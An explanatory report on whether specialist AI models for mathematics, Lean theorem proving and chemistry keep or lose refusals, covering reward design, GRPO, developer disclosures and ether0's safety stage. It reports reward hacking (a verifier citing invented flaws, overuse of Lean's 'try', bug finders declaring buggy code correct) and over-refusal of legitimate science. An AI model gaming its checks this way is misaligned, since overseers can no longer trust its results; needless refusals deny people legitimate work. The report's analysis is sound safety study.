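# The safety of specialist AI models for mathematics, theorem proving and science

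## What specialist models are and why their safety is in question

A specialist model is an AI model trained, or further trained, for one domain, such as solving mathematics problems, writing machine-checked proofs or designing molecules. One example is DeepSeekMath, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built for mathematics. Developers train general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to handle many kinds of requests, and usually give them safety training before release. Safety training is intended to make a model decline harmful requests or redirect them safely.

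Specialists of this sort are still language models, so a user can type any request into them, including one unrelated to mathematics or chemistry. But developers mostly judge a specialist by its scores in its own domain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, point out that a model adapted to one domain inherits a wide range of behaviours from its predecessor, many of which the domain's benchmark doesn't measure. A mathematics benchmark, for example, doesn't measure whether a model declines harmful requests. Whether a specialist does so depends on the model it came from and how that model was adapted.

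### How developers make a specialist

Some specialist models start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Others start from an instruction-trained model, which already behaves like an assistant. Developers then use one or more of three kinds of further training, and DeepSeekMath went through all three.

Continued pretraining keeps the task of predicting the next piece of text but changes the text. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe its purpose as giving the model specialized knowledge that later training can build on. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to pick out mathematical web pages and ran it over a public crawl of the web. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or about 120 billion tokens (a token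 is a word or a piece of one). They mixed these with code, research papers and ordinary prose and trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 500 billion tokens in total. The resulting DeepSeekMath model solved 36.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For a specialist, the data are usually problems with worked solutions, which the model learns to reproduce step by step. Shao and colleagues used 776,000 such examples, and their model's MATH score rose to 46.8%. Human experts can write the solutions, but many developers find that too expensive and have a stronger model write them, as Ren and colleagues report for medicine. Every problem in such a dataset comes with a solution, so the model never practices declining to answer.

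In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeekMath's last stage used about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, and raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark to 51.7%. A second neural network, trained to judge solutions, scored the attempts. Many later specialist models use a program for scoring instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checkers: algebra software or a proof assistant for mathematics, test cases for code, and a database lookup for facts.

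Lean is a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows, whoever or whatever produced the proof.

Chemists commonly write molecules as text in SMILES, a notation that represents each atom with one or two letters and adds symbols for bonds, branches and rings. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO, which stands for two carbons and an oxygen. The notation leaves out the hydrogens because the reader can infer them.

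Developers can also skip training stages. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known mathematics competition. It was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its reward did not cover.

### What the reward contains

A typical reward for one answer $y$ is

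$$r(y) = \text{format}(y) \times \text{accuracy}(y)$$

This version comes from *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* by Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), who used it for their chemistry model ether0. The format factor is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and the accuracy factor is 1 if the answer solves the problem; each is otherwise 0. An answer therefore earns 1 only if it is both readable by the checker and correct.

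Other developers use slightly different rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward adds format and accuracy scores with equal weight. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a right-or-wrong score to which developers sometimes add a format reward. *Euston* (2026), a model for judging mathematical claims, earns 1 for the right label and 0 for anything else. None of these formulas has a term for harmlessness, so a correct answer would earn the same score even if it were dangerous.

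The next step turns rewards into changes in the model. Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced with DeepSeekMath. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an "advantage", its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by four rather than three). The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

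Suppose that the third answer contains an arithmetic slip and the fourth is a polite refusal to help. Both have reward 0, so both get an advantage of −1. Adding format and accuracy instead of multiplying them does not help, because a refusal in the right layout then scores the same as a wrong answer in the right layout. Some versions of the formula, such as the one used in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then +0.5 for the two correct answers and −0.5 for both the mistake and the refusal.

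The size of the penalty depends on the other answers in the group. If three answers are correct and the fourth is a refusal, the mean reward is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the refusal gets an advantage of roughly −1.73. The penalty for refusing therefore grows as the model gets better at the problem. If all four answers are refusals, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward therefore does not discourage refusal on questions the model always refuses.

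GRPO usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This could in principle preserve the model's earlier behavior, but the penalty is often weak. Its coefficient was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and *Euston*. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did. The penalty applies to the model's responses to training problems, which for a mathematics model are about mathematics.

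### Why this does not settle the matter

Such training does not necessarily destroy refusal. The reward compares answers to the training questions, which are mathematics problems and hardly ever harmful. A model rightly loses points for refusing an algebra problem, but it is never asked to help with a crime during training, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages refusing such requests. The effect on refusal depends on how far the changes from training spread to requests unlike the training problems.

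Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that they need not spread. For a given prompt, they show that training changes the expected rate of safe responses by at most

$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a given line of response is safe, $g$ is the chance that it succeeds at the task, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The averages are over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Safety also does not change on a prompt where no response earns any reward, because $w$ is then constant. In their experiments on five sets of unsafe prompts, training of this kind also maintained or improved safety.

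The theorem has a gap because it describes an ideal model that reaches the best possible policy for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update on one question can change its answers to another. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this in small models that judged whether programs had bugs. When the reward for finding a bug was large enough, the models also began to call about half of the correct programs buggy. Those questions were closely related, though, and algebra has much less in common with a request for help with a crime.

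*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on solvable mathematics problems, with zero reward for wrong answers or unjustified refusals. It then tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information, where the right response was "I don't know". The trained models gave that response at most 2% of the time on the paper's own test set. When unanswerable problems, with a reward for admitting ignorance, made up a tenth of the training data, three of the models gave it between 73% and 90% of the time. The fourth, a small mathematics specialist, gave it only 1% of the time.

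So penalising a model for giving up on solvable problems can also make it less willing to give up on unsolvable ones. But admitting ignorance and declining to do harm are different behaviours, and a model could lose one while keeping the other. Li and colleagues argue more generally that training gives no direct signal to preserve behaviours outside its domain, so those behaviours may drift. They tested general knowledge and reasoning, but not refusal.

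Leaving safety out of the reward is a choice. When DeepSeek-AI used its reasoning recipe to build a general model, DeepSeek-R1, it added a safety reward from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a reward of 1 only for answers that pass a safety check and are not needless refusals. OpenAI went further with GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), its reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is. This reward has the same form as format times accuracy, with safety as one of the factors.

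### Never trained to refuse, or trained and weakened

Specialist models can answer harmful requests for different reasons. One may have been built from a base model with only domain training, so it never had safety training. Another may have been built from an instruction-trained model that used to refuse such requests, but the specialist training made it less likely to refuse.

Some of the mathematics models that Cho and colleagues examined came from Qwen2.5 base models, while a code model and several other mathematics models came from the instruction-trained versions. A specialist model can also be built from another specialist model. DeepSeekMath, for example, came from a base model that was already specialized in code. The label "instruction-trained" is only a rough guide to whether a model has had safety training, since a developer can teach a model to follow instructions without teaching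 it to refuse anything.

The usual safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a finished specialist has a refusal rate of 10%, training might have removed most of a strong tendency to refuse, or the starting model might never have had much of one. Showing a loss requires giving the same requests to the starting model and comparing the rates. The remedy also differs, because a developer who starts from a base model has to add safety training, while one who starts from a model that refuses can try to preserve that behavior.

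A high refusal rate is not enough, because a model can achieve one through over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal is a particular problem in science, where much knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues point out that a ban on all virology questions blocks ordinary researchers, but any looser rule may let dangerous details through. They also found that OpenAI's earlier model o3 could answer one request in full and refuse another for the same information, because only the second sounded malicious.

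Many specialist models have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can run and change the model. Outside researchers can then test it and compare it with its starting model, as Cho and colleagues did. But when people run the model themselves, no company can filter their requests or close their accounts, and they can try to train away refusals they dislike.

### Three different worries

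People who call a specialist model unsafe may have any of three things in mind.

A specialist model may answer harmful requests of any kind, including ones outside its field. For example, a mathematics model might write a threatening letter on demand. The refusal rate on a broad set of harmful requests is a reasonable measure of this problem. How much the problem matters depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and sources already allow. If a small mathematics model knows little outside its field, its answers to harmful requests may add almost no marginal risk.

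Harmful help within a model's specialty is harder to catch. A model that predicts whether a compound is toxic helps drug designers discard bad candidates, but it could also help someone who wants a poison. The request may contain only a molecule and a technical question, with no sign of its purpose. A model could therefore refuse every openly criminal request on a standard test and still be dangerous in its own field. It could also be more dangerous there than a general model of similar size, which may lack its specialist knowledge.

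The third worry is that a result can pass the checker and still be wrong, which can happen without a malicious user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the only failure mode of verifiable rewards, which is fair as a remark about correctness but leaves out the other two worries. The bug-finding models of Bottman and Oblomkov show how the problem can arise. A test can confirm that a program has a bug, but no finite set of tests can confirm that it has none, so the models were rewarded for the verdict "correct" without any check. When that guaranteed reward exceeded the average reward for looking for a bug, the models tended to stop looking and declare buggy programs correct. Refusal training would not have helped, because the request was harmless and the only person at risk was the one who believed the answer.

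## What developers of mathematics and proof models say about safety

Developers usually release a model with a technical paper, a licence and a model card, which is a short description on the download page. Developers of mathematics and proof models use these documents to describe training data and benchmark scores in detail, but they hardly mention harmful requests.

The table covers six open models and one closed one. For each, it lists the starting model, whether that model had safety training, whether the specialist training included safety data, whether the developer reports a safety test, and who may use the specialist model.

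| Model | Starting model | Safety training of starting model | Safety data in specialist training | Safety test | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, a base model for code | None | None | None | Open weights |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1 (2024) | DeepSeekMath | None | None (Lean only) | None | Open weights under DeepSeek's own licence, commercial use allowed |
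| Qwen2.5-Math (2024) | Qwen2.5 base models | None | None | None | Open weights |
| Goedel-Prover (2025) | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | None | None (Lean only) | None | Weights, code and data all public |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base | None | None | None | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Leanstral 1.5 (2026) | An earlier Leanstral, from the Mistral Small 4 family | Unclear | None | None | Open weights, Apache 2.0, and a free online service |
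| OpenAI's internal model (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None | Unreleased |

"None" means that the developer's account of training and results contains no mention of such work, though the developer may have done some without writing about it.

### Starting models and training data

Five of the six open models descend from base models, so they probably had little refusal behavior to lose. The sixth is Leanstral, a Lean model from the French company Mistral AI. Its model card, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, places it in the Mistral Small 4 family but does not specify whether the line began with a base model or an instruction-trained one.

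Qwen2.5-Math's specialist training gave the models little opportunity to learn to refuse. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned them on about 2.5 million step-by-step solutions and on other solutions that used a Python interpreter. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only problems that earlier versions of the model had solved in two to five of eight attempts. A question that the model always refused would have scored zero and been excluded.

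Some safety behavior could have come from the training text. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an instruction-trained general model, wrote many of the mathematical questions and answers in that trillion-token collection. If it had learned to refuse harmful requests, its text might have passed on a little of that tendency. But it was writing about mathematics, so it would have had few occasions to refuse anything.

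Goedel-Prover's training data leave even less room for refusals. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, started from 1.78 million mathematical statements in Lean. They used an existing prover to write 16 attempts at each one, checked the attempts with the Lean compiler, and kept one correct proof for every statement solved. They then fine-tuned a base model on these proofs and used the new model to write more, repeating this for eight rounds and starting from the same base model each time. This filter would remove a refusal written in English because it would not compile.

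Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model with safety training, contributed only theorem statements to Goedel-Prover. It translated 230,000 ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and Lin and colleagues used the 170,000 translations that compiled to train a second translator.

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Prover-V1 in a similar way, by fine-tuning DeepSeekMath on 8 million Lean statements with proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary language, so a compiler cannot check them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model, the verifier, to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The prover has to write a proof and then grade it, and its reward is

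$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's grade for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the model's own grade is close to the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0 if the model grades it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model grades it as worthless.

So this scheme does reward a kind of honesty. It could even give a refusal more credit than the usual right-or-wrong reward does, because a model that declined to write a proof and then graded its answer 0 might earn the same 0.24, more than a model that bluffed. That is still far below the reward for solving the problem.

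### What the developers did test

These developers also looked at behavior outside mathematics. Shao and colleagues compared the DeepSeekMath base model with the checkpoint they started from. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 42.9% to 54.9%. Its score on one programming test rose from 40.2% to 40.9%, and its score on another stayed at 52.6%. The same comparison would work for refusals.

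Developers also looked for unwanted behaviour in their models when it affected the mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right grade but citing flaws that didn't exist. They trained another model to catch this, and the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Lin and colleagues found that one form of further training raised the average number of uses of "try" from 1.5 to 10.9. "Try" is a Lean command that carries on whether or not a step works, and they treated its increased use as a shortcut related to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

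Mistral's documents use the word "safe", but not about harmful requests. *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), Mistral AI's announcement, describes checking finished work with a program called SafeVerify, which tests whether the model has really proved the theorems it was given. The model card includes a configuration file with the line "safety = neutral", a setting for the agent software that runs the model. The card also warns users to "be careful" with an option that automatically approves all of the model's changes. This is sensible advice about accidents, but it doesn't cover how the model handles malicious requests.

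### A release without a model card

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters, just before the May Day holiday in 2025, apparently without a model card. On the model's discussion page at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models, an early commenter joked in Chinese about the missing card and benchmark results. Others requested a technical report or asked about the licence. Two users proposed adding a README, the file that holds the model card.

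These comments are good evidence that the card was missing at first, but they don't show how long it stayed missing. One user asked how to talk to the model. Another advised that it was "not a model aligned for chat and general questions", so people who had just downloaded a very large model were getting advice about its proper use from a fellow user. "Aligned" here probably means tuned for conversation, and may have nothing to do with safety.

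### Licences

The licences put few limits on what people may do with these models. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, including commercial ones. Leanstral 1.5 has the same licence, and Mistral adds in the model card that users must not infringe anyone's rights, "including intellectual property rights". DeepSeek-Prover-V1's code is under the similarly permissive MIT licence, while its weights are under a licence written by DeepSeek.

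Some developers publish more than the weights. Lin and colleagues also released Goedel-Prover's code, its training data and the models that translate problems into Lean. Anyone can use these to study or retrain the prover.

An open licence does not prevent a developer from writing about safety. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two general models that are also available under Apache 2.0. OpenAI added a separate usage policy and wrote in the introduction that "safety is foundational" to its approach to open models. General models receive a wider range of requests, so their developers have more to explain, but Mistral and DeepSeek could still have written a paragraph about safety under their licences.

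When Mistral AI announced the first Leanstral in March 2026, it promised a technical report on the training. Its July announcement of version 1.5 instead gives a short outline, which lists further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety stage.

### Closed models and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The weights of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover are not public. Outsiders cannot compare such a model with the model it was trained from, so they depend more on what the company chooses to publish.

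Keeping a prover closed does little to limit access to its abilities if an open one is just as good. Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean. That was seven more than Seed-Prover 1.5 solved at its high setting. Mistral says its own model cost about $4 a problem and estimates that Seed-Prover cost $300 or more.

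OpenAI has published mathematical results from a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, posted on October 6, 2026, attributes them to an "internal frontier model". The release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, a month earlier.

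OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of the computing used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. It did not identify the starting model or describe any safety training or safety tests. The closest it came to discussing safety was saying that it is "working to responsibly release" the model.

This is probably a general model rather than a specialist one. OpenAI writes of evaluating its internal frontier models "on mathematics and other sciences", which suggests something broader. Its earlier mathematical results also came from general models. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI calls "our next major model". When an OpenAI model did well on Mathematical Olympiad problems, a researcher there said publicly that the company had not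 used a "narrow, task-specific methodology", The Decoder reported. These were different models, so the evidence is indirect. If the new model is also general, OpenAI will presumably publish a safety assessment at release, as it did for gpt-oss.

Some mathematicians object to the secrecy. In September 2026, a panel that advises OpenAI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin quotes its worry about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The panel was thinking of fairness to mathematicians, and I find that complaint easy to understand. But a company that has not finished testing the safety of a powerful general model has a good reason to hold it back, even if mathematicians would like to use it now.

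### What silence shows

A missing safety section is better evidence of a developer's priorities than of its model's behavior. Leanstral is the clearest example. If it began as an instruction-trained model, it may have kept refusals that Mistral does not report, or it may have lost them, and only testing could show which.

When developers describe a training stage completely and don't mention safety, the omission is stronger evidence that the stage did not include it. Shao, Luo and colleagues give the full reward for DeepSeekMath-V2, and it has no safety term. They give less detail about the fine-tuned model they started reinforcement learning from, describing its data only as reasoning data related to mathematics and code. This description makes safety examples unlikely but does not rule them out.

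DeepSeek, at least, seems to have left safety out of its mathematics papers by choice. In 2024, Shao and colleagues noted that most of the closed general models they compared with DeepSeekMath had been through "alignment procedures". By the time DeepSeekMath-V2 came out in November 2025, DeepSeek had already used a safety reward for its general model R1, so it knew how to do this work and evidently did not think a mathematics paper needed it.

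### The argument from narrow output

The best argument for leaving safety out, though developers do not make it explicitly, is that a prover would rarely need to refuse a request. A user supplies a theorem in Lean, the model returns a proof in Lean, and the compiler rejects anything else. A proof about prime numbers does no harm, and harmful text such as a threatening letter would not compile. Refusal training would take effort and might make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as proving a theorem about encryption. The compiler is also a stricter filter than refusal training because it does not rely on the model's judgment.

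Goedel-Prover takes a Lean statement and writes a complete proof, and its fine-tuning data were all in Lean. A website that ran Goedel-Prover, checked each answer and returned only valid proofs would have little need for the model to refuse requests. The website would still need to remove comments, which can contain any text because Lean ignores them when checking a proof.

Users of an open-weight model, however, don't have to run its output through the Lean compiler. They can type an ordinary English request and read the response. That response may be nonsense or it may be usable, and knowing that the developers meant the model for Lean isn't enough to tell which.

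The argument does not apply to half of the open models in the table, because they answer in ordinary language. DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math explain their solutions step by step, and DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs for human readers. Qwen2.5-Math also writes Python programs, and its developers offer a demonstration that runs them on the user's computer.

Leanstral writes Lean, but it is much less narrow than the argument requires. It accepts images as well as text, and in the model card Mistral invites users to ask it for "any coding task". A sample answer on the card mixes Lean with several paragraphs of English. The model also learned in training to edit files and run commands on a computer, where a mistaken or malicious command can do damage even if the final proof compiles.

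A valid proof can be dual use. Mistral tested Leanstral on 57 software repositories, using another tool to translate their Rust code into Lean. Leanstral guessed what each piece of code was supposed to do and tried to prove that it did so. If that failed, it tried to prove the opposite. The test found 47 apparent violations, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs, including five that nobody had reported on GitHub. A maintainer can use such a proof to fix a bug, and an attacker might use it to find one worth exploiting. The example Mistral describes is a fairly mundane overflow that could crash a program or corrupt data, so the result is a reason to test provers on security tasks but doesn't show that Leanstral is dangerous.

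The argument is stronger for small models, which have less room for knowledge outside mathematics. Small models can also be good provers. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) includes a model with 8 billion parameters that beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean. *QED-Nano* (2026) also uses what its title calls a "tiny model". A developer who wants to rely on narrowness would do better to start from a model of this size than from a very large one trained on most of the web.

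The performance of general models weakens another part of the case, the claim that safety training interferes with proof writing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists Anthropic's Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September 2026 with excerpts from the reasoning of its general model, Claude. Safety training evidently did not stop Claude from doing advanced work in Lean, though it might impair a much smaller model more.

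Cost is a fairer excuse for university groups, which often build provers without a company's safety staff. *NanoProof* (2026), an open Lean prover, received support from Charles University's grant agency and time on a European supercomputer. A project like that could easily run a basic safety test, even though adding safety training would be a real burden. Lin and colleagues generated 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements in six hours on 64 graphics processors, or about 1,300 proofs a second. The same machines could answer 500 harmful requests in a few seconds at most, though someone would still have to judge the answers.

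## What developers of chemistry and science models say about safety

Chemistry models propose molecules, predict their properties and suggest reactions that make them. A molecule can be dangerous in itself, which is rarely true of a Lean proof, so developers of chemistry models have more reason than developers of provers to discuss harmful requests. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, discussed them when it released its chemistry model ether0 in June 2025.

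### Where the open models come from

Several well-known open chemistry models are built on base models, as most of the mathematics models are. Shanghai AI Laboratory built ChemLLM on the base version of its InternLM2 model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ChemDFM on Meta's original LLaMA, and a group at Ohio State University made LlaSMol by fine-tuning several base models, of which Mistral 7B worked best. If the finished models refuse any requests, they probably learned to do so in later training.

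TxGemma and Intern-S1 are harder to classify. Google made TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, from Gemma 2. It also trained the conversational version on general instruction data, which may have included some refusals. Intern-S1, a much larger science model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 and handles images and ordinary conversation as well as science. It is close to a general model, so a safety test for it should cover the same wide range of requests as a test for a general model. Intern-S1 has an Apache 2.0 licence, while users of TxGemma must accept Google's terms for its health models.

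Developers who want to add refusals to a chemistry model can start from published methods. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) introduces one, LibraAlign, using chemistry as its example. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and the model learns to favor the preferred one. The data contain a balance of illegal requests, for which the preferred answer is a refusal, and legitimate requests, for which it is a helpful reply. A model that refused everything would therefore do badly on half of the task.

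### How FutureHouse made ether0

Given a question in English, ether0 reasons in English and answers with a molecule or a reaction written in SMILES. Narayanan and colleagues started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, an instruction-trained general model with 24 billion parameters. They don't describe its safety training or report how often it refused harmful chemistry requests.

To teach this model the format, they first fine-tuned it on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, many of which reached the wrong answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train seven copies on different kinds of chemistry problems. The developers collected 186,010 good answers from these copies, used them to fine-tune a single model, and trained that model on all the tasks together. The full set had 640,730 problems.

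The problem set's "Safety" category has 5,687 multiple-choice questions about chemical hazards, such as which of several molecules belongs to a given hazard class. Another 342 questions are about the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. The category contains no refusals. This knowledge of hazards is dual use, and a model needs some of it to recognize a dangerous request.

Chemistry training removed the original Mistral model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. It may also have removed some refusals, but Narayanan and colleagues do not compare the trained model's refusals with the original's. They report that after chemistry training the model was "capable of aiding a user with unsafe chemistry tasks". They then added a safety stage.

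### The safety stage

Narayanan and colleagues put safety training last for two reasons. They did not want it to limit what the model explored while learning chemistry, and they wanted a procedure they could apply to any model from the same pipeline.

The developers wrote three kinds of questions. The first were openly dangerous requests. The second looked like the model's ordinary training problems, such as proposing a reaction or changing a molecule's solubility, but involved known chemical weapons. The third were harmless questions that shared words with the dangerous ones, and the model was supposed to answer these.

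This is a better design than a list of openly criminal requests, because the model also has to recognize a weapon from its molecular structure. The harmless questions discourage it from refusing whenever it sees a word like "deadly". They are a weaker check on whether it refuses to discuss a legitimate compound because the structure resembles a weapon's.

The developers also wrote example refusals, each with a passage of reasoning before it. They then trained the model on a mixture of safety questions and ordinary chemistry problems using GRPO, which rewards each answer relative to others in its group. For each safety question, the model wrote four answers, and the developers added a prepared fifth answer with a reward of 1.

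The fifth answer solves a problem with learning to refuse by trial and error. Suppose that all four of the model's own answers help with a dangerous request and earn 0. Without the inserted refusal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With it, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{1-0.2}{0.4} = +2, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{0-0.2}{0.4} = -0.5$$

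Training now makes the refusal more likely and the four harmful answers less likely. Once all four of the model's own answers are refusals and each gets a reward of 1, the advantages return to zero and training stops making refusals more likely.

The developers change the usual GRPO formula for the inserted answer. GRPO normally multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version of the model that wrote the answer. Because the model did not write the prepared refusal, the developers set the denominator to 1, so the multiplier is just the token's probability under the current model. As a result, very unlikely wording is reinforced only weakly at first, and more strongly as it becomes more likely.

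The safety stage processed less than 4% as many groups of answers as the all-task stage before it. It ran for 120 steps of 104 questions each, or 12,480 groups, including those for ordinary chemistry problems. The all-task stage ran for 434 steps of 768 questions each, or about 333,000 groups. The safety stage also used fewer graphics processors, 104 instead of 384.

Its penalty for drifting from a reference copy had a coefficient of 0.005. The developers set the reference to change every 256 steps, so it would have stayed fixed throughout the 120 steps. If the reference was the model that had just finished chemistry training, the penalty helped preserve its chemical skills but also made the new refusals slightly harder to learn.

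### What the refusal rate covers

After this stage, ether0 refused 80% of unsafe questions. Narayanan and colleagues compared its chemistry scores before and after and found no meaningful loss on the tasks they measured.

The 80% is an overall rate, and the preprint's text does not give separate rates for openly dangerous requests and technical questions about weapons. A model could refuse nearly all of the first kind and far fewer of the second. If the test had equal numbers of each, rates of 100% and 60% would average to 80%. The text also omits the number of test questions and whether the safety training had included the compounds in them. Refusing questions about a compound seen in training is easier than recognizing that a new one is dangerous.

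ether0's refusal rate is less certain if the safety test was small. The chemistry benchmark has 25 questions per task. If the safety test was the same size, ether0 refused 20 of 25 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate is about 61% to 91%.

The tests behind the finding that chemical ability survived are also small. On a 25-question task, one extra mistake lowers the score by four percentage points, so the comparison could miss a modest loss but would show a large one. According to the *ether0* model card, the benchmark includes questions about hazard classes. If safety training had made the model refuse all questions about toxicity, its score on those would have fallen sharply.

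FutureHouse's documents are inconsistent about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In the release announcement, *ether0*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) write that they red-teamed the model "for general risk" and reported the work in their manuscript. The manuscript has no section on red-teaming. It describes the safety questions and the refusal rate, which may be what they meant, but not who attacked the model, how long they spent or what they tried.

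The reasoning ether0 produces is often strange, so reading it might not show testers whether the model recognized a dangerous compound. During training, the model invented words, omitted parts of molecules and mixed languages. When the developers filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters, a later version began to use Cyrillic ones. They write in the announcement that "the longer we train for, the more alien the reasoning becomes". They filtered out the worst examples to improve quality, which also raised the model's scores by a few percentage points. They did not present this as a safety measure, though clearer reasoning would help anyone trying to monitor the model.

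### Different versions of the documents

Someone who reads only one account of ether0 may not learn that it had safety training. FutureHouse's copy of the preprint describes the safety stage, its settings and its results. Another public version leaves out the safety settings and results, and treats the all-task training as the last stage. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, also by Narayanan and colleagues, gives the number of training tasks as 577,790 instead of 640,730 and does not mention safety. The abstract of FutureHouse's copy does not mention safety either, so the NeurIPS abstract may only omit it for lack of space.

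So a mathematics paper that leaves out safety training is weaker evidence than it seems that there was none.

FutureHouse also explains in the model card that the card's benchmark scores are for the released weights, while the preprint's are for the model before its safety stage. The card's scores are therefore the better guide to how well the public model does chemistry.

An earlier version of ether0's model card said that FutureHouse had trained the model to refuse requests about compounds on two schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. An edit by whitead, presumably co-author Andrew White, replaced that passage. The current card adds that the developers also trained the model to refuse questions about "standard malicious topics like making explosives or poisons". The earlier card said that the model's knowledge of toxicity did not pose a "significant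 safety risk", while the current one says that it does not pose "a safety risk". The current card gives no new test result to support this stronger claim.

Schedule 1 of the treaty lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, schedule 2 lists dangerous chemicals with some legitimate uses, and schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The safety training covered the first two schedules, which is sensible if the aim was to avoid refusing requests from ordinary industrial chemists. But the treaty also bans the use of unlisted toxic chemicals as weapons, and a list of known compounds can't include those that nobody has made yet.

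### Why FutureHouse released it

FutureHouse wanted other researchers to use ether0 and to copy its method in other sciences, so it released the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the benchmark and the code for the rewards. It argued that this was safe because the model usually refuses to design internationally controlled compounds, the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are already public, and the model offers little practical help with making them.

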